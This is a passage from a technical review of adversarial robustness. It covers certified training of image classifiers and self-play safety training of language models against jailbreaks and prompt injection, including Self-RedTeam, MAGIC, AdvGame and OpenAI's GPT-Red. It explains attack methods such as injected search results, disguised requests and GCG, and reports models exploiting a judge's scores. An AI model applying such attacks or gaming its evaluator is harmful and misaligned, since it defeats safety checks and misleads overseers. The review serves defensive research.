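If the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is impractical to compute, the distance that a good attack finds might serve as an estimate. Marro and Lombardi tested this on networks small enough for the exact distance to be computed. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine networks per dataset, using three designs and three training methods. On every image they ran seven attacks, including PGD, the single-step attack and plain random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example found. They compared its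 distance with the exact distance, which they computed with a solver called MIPVerify.

On average, the pool of attacks overestimated the exact distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, or by 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. On CIFAR-10, the error was smaller than one step of an 8-bit colour value for more than 98% of the images. The error was also regular enough that a straight-line correction removed most of it. The faster attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, whereas the main experiment, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

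Even a 2% error can change the result for an image near the limit. If the pool's closest adversarial example is 8.1/255 away and this overestimates the minimum distance by 2.2%, the true minimum is about 7.9/255, so the image is not safe at 8/255.

There are stronger reasons not to expect the same accuracy on large networks. The networks Marro and Lombardi tested had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones classified at most 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also left out the cases where the solver could not prove that it had found the minimum, 12% of those on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and attacks may well do worst on these. For a large network nobody has the exact distances, so nobody can measure the error or fit the correction. A defence that misleads gradient attacks, whether by accident or design, could also make the estimate far too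 high without any warning. Marro and Lombardi limit their results to the networks and data they tested.

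## What changes when the learner trains against a verifier's bound?

Adversarially trained networks are very hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained one CIFAR-10 network for a perturbation limit of 2/255 and another for 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the networks classified 73.26% and 41.62% of test images correctly, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified 1.2% of the first 500 images for the first network and none for the second. *Certified training* puts a verifier's bound into the training loop so that the finished network is easier to certify.

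### A follower with extra powers

For each wrong class, a verifier computes a number that the correct class's lead over it cannot fall below. Putting these worst-case leads into the cross-entropy gives a loss *L̄*. Cross-entropy rises as the leads shrink, so

$$L(\theta,\, x+\hat\delta,\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\;\le\;\bar L(\theta, x, y)$$

where δ̂ is the change that an attack found. Adversarial training lowers the left side. Certified training lowers the right side, by solving

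$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\bar L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Training against a verifier's bound is still a leader-follower game in which the learner leads, but the follower is now a fictitious attacker, stronger than any real one. With interval bounds on the earlier network of two ReLU units, for example, the fictitious attacker can in effect send *x* = 1 to one unit and *x* = −1 to the other at once. A network that withstands this attacker also withstands every real attacker.

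The inequality holds for every θ, so the bound is valid even if the learner doesn't reach an optimum. If *L̄*, with base-2 logarithms, averages 0.6 over a set of images, no attack can make the network fail on more than 60% of them. An attack loss of 0.6 gives no such limit. The gradient is also simpler to justify than in adversarial training. Interval bounds are an explicit formula in the parameters, so the formula's gradient already includes the follower's reaction, and the learner needs neither Danskin's theorem nor a perfect search. Training can still stop at poor parameters, where the bound is valid but high.

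### Training on interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) got the simplest version of training against a verifier's bound to work in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

1. Write the range of every input value as a centre μ and a half-width *r*, which starts at the attacker's limit ε.
2. For a layer with weights *W* and biases *b*, compute the new centre *W*μ + *b* and the new half-width |*W*|*r*, where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. For a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of each range.
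3. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The cross-entropy of these scores is *L̄*.
4. Take a gradient step on κ*L* + (1 − κ)*L̄*, where *L* is the loss on the unaltered image.

For example, suppose a unit computes 2*a* − *b* with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The centre is 0.8 and the half-width is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

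Bounding each class's score separately can understate the worst-case lead of one class over another. Suppose the score for "cat" is *h* + 1 and the score for "dog" is *h*, with *h* between 1 and 3. Separate bounds give at least 2 for "cat" and at most 3 for "dog", so the worst-case lead for "cat" comes out as −1, even though the actual lead is always 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by merging the subtraction into the last layer and bounding the difference directly.

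To keep training stable, the limit ε grows slowly from zero to its target, and κ falls from 1 to ½. With κ at ½, twice the total loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The method needs little computation. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for an earlier certified method based on a tighter relaxation.

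Interval bounds are usually very loose, but training against them changes the network so that they become tight. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, intervals alone certified 31.56% of test images for the trained network, and a far slower exact solver certified 32.04%. Intervals ignore any cancellation between units, so training pushes the network to rely on it less. This restriction reduces ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, an ordinary network classified 51.16% of unaltered images correctly, while the interval-trained one classified 15.96% correctly and had 6.13% of all images certified at 1/255.

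### Mixing an attack with a bound

Later methods weaken the fictitious follower. SABR, which *Certified Training* (2022) introduced, computes interval bounds only over a small box inside the perturbation set. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes its loss as

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon-\tau}\; \bar L_\tau(\theta, x', y)$$

where *L̄*_τ is the interval loss over a box of half-width τ around *x*′. In practice, PGD picks the box. Suppose an attack moves a red value from 120 to its limit of 128, and τ is a tenth of the limit. SABR puts the centre at 127.2 and bounds the network's output for values between 126.4 and 128. Together, the possible boxes cover the whole perturbation set, so the exact maximum would still be a valid bound. The guarantee fails because PGD may pick the wrong box.

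MTL-IBP, one of three methods from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simply averages the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,\, x+\hat\delta,\, y)+\alpha\,\bar L(\theta, x, y)$$

With an attack loss of 0.2, an interval loss of 3.0 and α = 0.1, the learner minimises a training loss of 0.48. The true worst-case loss could be 0.9, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound on it. Dividing 0.48 by α gives 4.8, which is a valid but useless bound. A second method, CC-IBP, mixes the leads of the correct class before computing the cross-entropy. De Palma and colleagues call such losses *expressive* because they rise continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the verifier's bound at α = 1. SABR has the same property, with τ/ε in place of α.

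The weight α determines how much certification relies on training and how much on the verifier used afterwards. When α is near 1, even a basic relaxation can certify the network, but ordinary accuracy is low. Even branch and bound fails to certify the network if α is near 0. The best value in between depends on the verifier, and a more precise verifier allows a smaller α. For one MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a relaxation certified 51.35% of images and branch and bound certified 63.24%. De Palma and colleagues found that the α whose loss comes closest to the true worst-case loss need not produce the best network.

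Two methods from 2026 add a *teacher*, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma's CC-Dist takes the CC-IBP loss and penalises the new network, the student, when its last layer of internal values differs from the teacher's. AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the attack loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\hat\delta)\big)+\alpha\,\bar L(\theta, x, y)$$

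The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities on the altered image are from the teacher's on the original. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's ideal lead for "cat" over "dog" is ln 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target, since a larger lead always lowers it. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. When they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, accuracy on unaltered and attacked images rose, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

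### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

A tighter relaxation gives the follower fewer impossible moves, so it should make a better training target. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, proved this for a perfect optimiser. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, then on any given network it certifies every image that the looser one certifies. This holds on the looser relaxation's best network too, so the tighter relaxation's own best network must certify at least as many images.

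In their experiments the opposite happened. They trained and certified networks with five relaxations, and measured each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinary network. The last two columns give certified accuracy in per cent, for perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
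| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2 | Out of memory |

The first of the two parts of their explanation is *discontinuity*, meaning that a tiny change in the parameters can make a bound jump. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(*x* + *w*) + 1, with *x* between −1 and 1 and a single parameter *w*. For any *w* between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, whose slope is 0 if the negative part of the ReLU's input range is longer and 1 if the positive part is longer. If *w* is zero or less, the slope is 0 and the bound is exact, at 1. If *w* is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to *w*. At *w* = 0.1, a learner following the gradient to raise the bound would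 therefore increase *w*, because the gradient doesn't reflect the jump to 1 when *w* falls to zero.

The second part is *sensitivity*, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of a small change to the first layer's weights. Interval bounds stay piecewise linear at any depth. DeepZ and CROWN use slopes that are ratios of earlier bounds, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. With three layers of weights and 100 units in each, the bound is, in the worst case, a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

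The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. In a more controlled test on MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval bounds. The continuous version certified 80.0%. A tighter version with a few artificial jumps certified 81.8%, and one with very many jumps certified 57.0%. Tightness therefore helps until the harm from discontinuities outweighs the benefit. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat intervals.

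Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the optimisation instead. They average the loss over small random changes to the parameters, which turns jumps into slopes and makes local optima shallower. In one comparison, training with ordinary gradients reached 91.23% certified accuracy with intervals and 90.04% with CROWN. The more efficient of two smoothing methods reached 90.46% with intervals and 91.88% with CROWN. This reversal supports the view that optimisation causes the paradox. But smoothed CROWN training beats ordinary interval training by only 0.65 points, and the leading methods for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 still use intervals.

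### The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several older methods with an automated search over their settings. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, both in per cent, with separate networks for each limit. For the retuned methods, it gives results from the listed settings with the highest certified accuracy.

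| Method | Unaltered, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, retuned | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

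SortNet is an older design without ReLU units. Its outputs never change by more than its input does, so a large enough lead for the top class certifies the prediction by itself. At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table, slightly below the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified for a network in the verification competition's larger test.

At 2/255, mixing attacks with bounds raised certified accuracy by about nine points over intervals alone. At 8/255 it added almost nothing. AD-CERT is half a point ahead of the 2018 method, and Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to half a point across repeated training runs. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already reported that the advantage of newer methods shrinks when the older ones get equally careful tuning. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images.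 Kaulen and colleagues got consistently worse trade-offs at 2/255 when they chose settings on separate images.

### Where the missing accuracy goes

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT networks with their adversarially trained teachers, which makes it possible to split the gap:

| | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unaltered images | 88.67 | 73.55 |
| AD-CERT, unaltered images | 79.21 | 53.69 |
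| Teacher under AutoAttack | 72.41 | 41.99 |
| AD-CERT under AutoAttack | 68.39 | 36.69 |
| AD-CERT, certified | 65.08 | 35.84 |

A perfect verifier could certify at most the share of images a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. For the AD-CERT networks, loose bounds at verification therefore lower certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255. Training accounts for the other differences from the teacher, which are 4.0 and 5.3 points of accuracy under attack, respectively, and 9.5 and 19.9 points on unaltered images. These drops reflect over-regularisation, which means the training loss restricts the network so much that it fits the images less well. This split between verification and training is approximate, because the teacher's true robustness may be below its accuracy under AutoAttack.

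The verifier is the obstacle to certifying the teachers. It certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, although many are probably safe. So loose bounds do harm mostly indirectly, by forcing the learner to choose a network on which the bounds are tighter.

At 8/255, a better verifier would not be enough for AD-CERT to match SortNet. A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack, and AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

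At 2/255, the choice of training method can also trade robustness against ease of verification. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings, it had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with 68.38% and 65.20% for AD-CERT. CC-Dist may be the more robust network despite its lower certified accuracy. Settings tuned for CC-Dist might narrow the gap in certified accuracy.

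The gap to the best adversarially trained models is much wider. The leader in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 39 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. But about 33 of those points separate that model from AD-CERT's teacher, a seven-layer network that also has no certificates, so they reflect differences in network size, data and training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a leading adversarially trained model trained on 300 million generated images. Generated images also raise the certified accuracy of networks like SortNet by up to eight points, but each doubling of the training set adds only a roughly fixed amount.

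## Do games between language models yield safety guarantees?

Certificates for image classifiers all depend on a perturbation set that someone can write down, such as every image within 8/255 of the original. Language models have no natural equivalent. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can rephrase the request, wrap it in a story, translate it or spread it over several messages, and the result may share no words with the original. Several groups now train one language model to write such prompts while another learns to withstand them. Some have proved that the ideal end point of this training is safe, but nobody has shown that training reaches it.

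### What changes when the attacker writes text

The attacker is a language model that writes a prompt *x*. The learner trains a second model, which most of these papers call the defender, to write a reply *y*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions that conflict with those the model should follow, often in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else.

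Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last 20 tokens of a prompt have 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check. Limiting how many tokens the attacker can change doesn't ensure that the request keeps its meaning, since one word can reverse it, and the limit also rules out complete rewrites that preserve it. Training therefore usually starts from a *seed* request, and another model checks that the attacker's version keeps its intent.

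The payoff also changes, because nobody has labelled every possible reply to every possible prompt, whereas a photograph of a cat has a known correct class. A *judge*, usually another language model, labels whether each reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Both players train on these labels, which can be wrong. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples some outputs, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

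A model that refused everything would never do harm, so the seeds include harmless requests and the learner loses points for refusing them.

### Why an equilibrium would be safe

In Self-RedTeam, a single model alternates between attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe.

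The attacker's payoff *u*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the judge finds the reply unsafe, 0 if the reply is a refusal, and between −1 and 0 if the reply is safe and of some use. Let *V* be its average at the equilibrium. The proof uses one possible change of strategy for each player.

1. The learner could switch to a model that refuses every prompt, for a payoff of 0. No switch helps the learner at an equilibrium, so *V* is at most 0.
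2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt *x* every time. No switch helps the attacker either, so the payoff from *x* is at most *V*.

Together, for every prompt *x*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[u(x,y)\right]\;\le\;V\;\le\;0$$

An unsafe reply has a payoff of 1, so if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, that reply must be safe.

The proof is correct, but its premise contains much of the conclusion. As with image classifiers, confirming that the attacker is at an equilibrium is as hard as verifying the model, because it requires showing that no prompt would give the attacker more than *V*.

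### Testing the assumptions

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one. Suppose training gets close, so that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The same two steps then bound the payoff from each prompt by 2ε. If ε = 0.05 and the model's safe replies are all refusals, the model could still give an unsafe reply to some prompt one time in ten.

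In practice, training tests only the prompts that the attacker happens to write, so a learner can do almost perfectly in training and still fail often on other prompts. Liu and colleagues report that the learner's replies were harmless in nearly 100% of games late in training, and take this as a sign that training approaches the safe region. But their five trained models gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection.

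The theorem also requires an attacker who can send any prompt. In training, however, the attacker must keep the seed's intent and follow a set format. Liu and colleagues treat such rules as limits on each player's strategies, and argue that the theorem then holds unchanged against every permitted attacker. This argument has a gap, because the first step of the proof relies on a model that refuses everything, and their example of a limit on the learner forbids refusing harmless requests. The proof could instead use a model that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones, but it would then have to assume that some permitted model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

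"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge labels the reply safe. If the judge misses some kind of harmful reply, an equilibrium can include it. Liu and colleagues checked that their gains were not specific to one judge. In one check, they ran PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt after seeing the replies, and had a different judge score the results. PAIR's success rate against the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the judge is correct on every reply.

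Finally, language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get different replies, and the inequality limits only their average payoff. Suppose there are two prompts, A and B. The best possible reply to A is a refusal, worth 0 to the attacker, and the model always gives it. The model's reply to B is excellent and safe 60% of the time, worth −1 to the attacker, and unsafe 40% of the time, worth 1, for an average of −0.2. An attacker who always sends A would therefore do worse by sending B. The learner never faces B, so it gains nothing by improving its reply. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the model's reply to B is unsafe 40% of the time.

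### A guarantee for each reply

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this last gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. In its sequential game, the learner's model reads the attacker's prompt before replying. A *subgame perfect* equilibrium requires the model to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

For any prompt, let *m* be the lowest payoff that a reply can give the attacker. The model can always give a safe reply such as a refusal, so *m* is at most 0. If the model sometimes gave a reply with a payoff above *m*, the attacker's average payoff would also be above *m*, and the model could lower it by always giving a reply with payoff *m*. Every reply that the model gives with positive probability must therefore have a payoff of exactly *m*, so the judge classifies it as safe. In the example, the model would have to stop giving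 the unsafe reply to B.

This guarantee is stronger than Self-RedTeam's, but it still assumes a correct judge and an exact solution. It also requires the learner to be optimal on every prompt, not only those the attacker sends. The proof doesn't use the attacker. In effect, the theorem says that a model that always gives the reply the judge scores highest never gives one the judge labels unsafe. Ordinary language models can't meet this condition exactly if they sample from their full range of outputs, because they give every token a nonzero probability.

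Wen and colleagues call the exact equilibrium "generally intractable" for large language models and approximate it. They use separate models for the attacker and the learner, because one set of parameters would receive conflicting updates, and they switch which model they train every 15 steps. While the attacker is frozen, the learner improves only on the prompts that this attacker writes, so training again doesn't require it to reply well to every prompt.

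After adversarial training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 2.3% of the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTest, down from 36.5%. Attackers that adapt to the model succeeded much more often. One such attacker plans conversations over several turns and uses ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% before training.

### Why AdvGame gives the players different goals

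Both theorems treat the contest over safety as zero-sum or close to it. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum form because it can reward attacks that reveal no harmful behavior. If the attacker's payoff is the learner's loss, the attacker wins whenever it makes the model produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, even if it finds no prompt that elicits harm. As with the margin attack on classifiers, the remedy is to give the attacker a separate objective.

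In the AdvGame method, the attacker tries to make the learner mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or harmless requests for harmful ones. When the seed is harmful, the attacker is rewarded if the learner complies, and the learner is rewarded if it steers towards safe information. When the seed is harmless, the rewards are reversed. Neither player is rewarded for gibberish.

AdvGame also changes how the judge works. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are poor at giving consistent scores but better at choosing between two replies. The judge therefore sees a pair and picks a winner. A standard model of such choices links them to an underlying reward *R*:

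$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y)-R(y'))}}$$

A reward gap of 1 gives the better reply a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training raises the probability of each winning reply relative to the losing one.

The game also penalizes each player, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. If the players could set the probability of every reply to every prompt separately, this penalty would give the game exactly one equilibrium. The learner could still give unsafe replies at that equilibrium, because its best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor proportional to *e*^(*R*/β), which is never zero. Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe reply 30% of the time and a safe one otherwise, the safe reply's reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.1. The unsafe reply then has a probability of about 1 in 50,000 at the equilibrium.

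These results are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several branches of rewrites. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that is usually unreadable.

| | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench prompts | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak prompts | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR succeeds | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
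| TAP succeeds | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG succeeds | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Answers harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame does far better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks but slightly worse against GCG, whose unreadable strings AdvGame's attacker never learns to imitate. Paulus and colleagues leave such strings out of training because a separate filter can catch them.

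The paper describes the trained model as both safer and more helpful. This description fits Qwen better than Llama3.1-8B. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 33.6 to 41.0, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

The gains also can't all come from dropping the zero-sum form. A variant with separate players and the new goals, but with numerical scores from the judge, still gave harmful replies to 14.9% of the HarmBench prompts, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. The judge's preferences between replies seem to matter more. When Paulus and colleagues kept AdvGame's preference training but had the judge score each reply separately, the share of harmful replies on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, even though the rewards recorded during training looked better. They suspect that the models learned to exploit the judge's scores.

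### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run the largest published game of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and specialises in prompt injection. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

1. The system picks a task, a model to attack, a goal such as leaking private data, and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result.
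2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the model, sees what the model does, and revises the draft. It can repeat this a limited number of times.
3. The attacker submits one final attack. Automatic checks give it no reward if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The model carries on with its task, with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the model earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
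5. Reinforcement learning updates both.

Each round is a leader-follower game in which the learner leads, because the attacker can study a fixed model before choosing an attack. Both the learner and the attacker change over many rounds.

#### Does it help to train the attacker?

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained separate models against three kinds of attacker: a frozen one, a frozen one that could query the model before submitting an attack, and one that learned alongside the model. The model facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct injection, where the attack arrives in the chat itself.

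They also tested attackers from different stages of training against models from different stages. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every version of the model. If the players had been cycling through the same strategies, as in the simple games earlier, later attackers should have lost some of their ability to break older versions.

In the smaller studies, freezing the attacker so that it doesn't learn had more mixed effects. With AdvGame, it raised the share of harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. With MAGIC, the learning attacker mainly made the model more useful. Freezing it lowered the share of harmful replies from 19.8% to 12.7%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered in XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, from 94.5% to 81.2%.

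Attackers also tend to reuse the same tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In Self-RedTeam, where the defender also learns, no tactic exceeded 30%. But in preliminary runs by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker facing a single learning defender still often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. A population of defenders with different weaknesses reduced this problem, because no one trick worked on all of them. When an attacker trained against nine models, the attacks it found against one often failed when replayed against the other eight.

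#### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues reran the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition, which neither model had trained on. GPT-Red could query its target before each submission, and less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack that had succeeded in the competition, except one that the researchers judged to be a grading mistake.

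GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). These figures count scenarios with at least one success, so they aren't comparable with the 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the new model, failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

GPT-5.6 did less well on other held-out tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some datasets and all coding tasks that involve tools. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test, though some of the shortfall reflects noisy labels and ambiguous cases. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the model's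 system card, which describes its safety tests, also gave higher failure rates for attacks through tools and outside content than for direct attacks.

OpenAI's system cards give the same kind of evidence about jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. It also reproduces each jailbreak that people report, addresses it and tests again. In the card for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on known jailbreaks, outside testers and its newest automated attackers. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones.

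### How many kinds of attack must training cover?

Attackers can combine techniques for disguising a request, such as role play, metaphor or an uncommon language. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the learner moves first, dividing a limited budget *c* among pairs of a harmful intent and a combination of techniques. The attacker then uses the least protected combination for each intent.

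Suppose that effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other. If there are *N* combinations, the learner's best way to protect one intent is to spread the effort evenly, since the attacker will look for the weakest spot. A unit of budget then raises the chance of blocking that intent by only 1/*N*. The learner does best to spend everything on the most common intent, which occurs with probability *p*, and the attacker's success rate is

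$$1-\frac{c}{N}\,p$$

With 20 techniques, a budget of 10 and two equally common intents, attacks succeed 75% of the time if the attacker uses one technique at a time (*N* = 20). The success rate rises to 97.4% if the attacker combines techniques in pairs (*N* = 190) and to 99.6% with triples (*N* = 1,140).

This result depends on the assumption that protection never carries over. In the general version of the game, effort on one combination can also count towards others. If it counted fully towards all of them, a budget of 2 would be enough to block both intents, however many combinations there were. Real language models fall somewhere in between, since GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in tests held back from its training, but far from all. Elaborate disguises can also make the model lose track of the hidden request and give the attacker a less useful answer. Wu and colleagues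 include this effect in an extended version of their game.

They also suggest that the learner can escape the problem of numbers by giving harmless but plausible replies to some attacks, so that the attacker treats them as successes and keeps repeating those attacks. This works only while the attacker can't tell false answers from real ones.

### Evidence from attacks, and certificates that do exist

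As with images, each success rate above is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. The figure of less than 4% is also limited because GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker used to test it. GPT-Red adapts to its target, which makes a collapse like that of the image networks trained against single-step attacks less likely. But GPT-Red was trained using models only up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better.

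An attacker's chance of success also grows with repeated attempts, as it does against randomised classifiers. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single reliable attack would be worse, since the attacker could reuse it.

Robustness certificates for language models exist only for much more restricted attackers. If the attacker can only replace words with listed synonyms, a verifier can apply interval bounds to a small text classifier, much as it does to an image network. There are also robustness proofs for the tiny sentence classifiers in the verification competition. These results do not cover models that write free text in reply to arbitrary prompts.

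The erase-and-check method certifies a filter placed in front of a large model. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The filter checks the full text and every version with 1 to 20 tokens removed from the end, and rejects the text if any version looks harmful. One of these versions is the original prompt, so if the filter recognises 90% of a set of harmful prompts without an attack, it rejects at least 90% of them whatever the attacker adds.

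The proof holds even if the filter can't interpret the added text. It doesn't cover a rewritten request, because no version of the text the filter checks would match the original. The number of versions to check also grows quickly when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For up to three insertions in a text of 100 tokens, the filter has to check 166,751 versions, and each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt.

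SmoothLLM borrows the idea of randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a few characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies show a successful jailbreak. If each of ten copies independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, more than half of them will do so about 97% of the time. But this guarantee assumes that small changes usually break the attack. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on Qwen2.5-7B with HarmBench requests. It reduced the success rate of GCG, which uses fragile, unreadable strings, from 43.9% to 20.0%. But the success rate of AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts, rose from 47.8% to 62.2%.

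## When does a certificate or a failed attack show that a system is secure?

SmoothLLM helps against GCG but not against AutoDAN, so a tester's conclusion about it will vary with the attack they use. Every attack success rate and certificate depends on the rules of a particular game, including what the attacker may change and what counts as a win, and a real attacker doesn't have to follow those rules.

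### Letting the attacker answer the finished defence

Many evaluations run a new defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. This reverses the order of moves, because the learner can fit the defence to attacks that no longer change. If *A*₀ is the collection,

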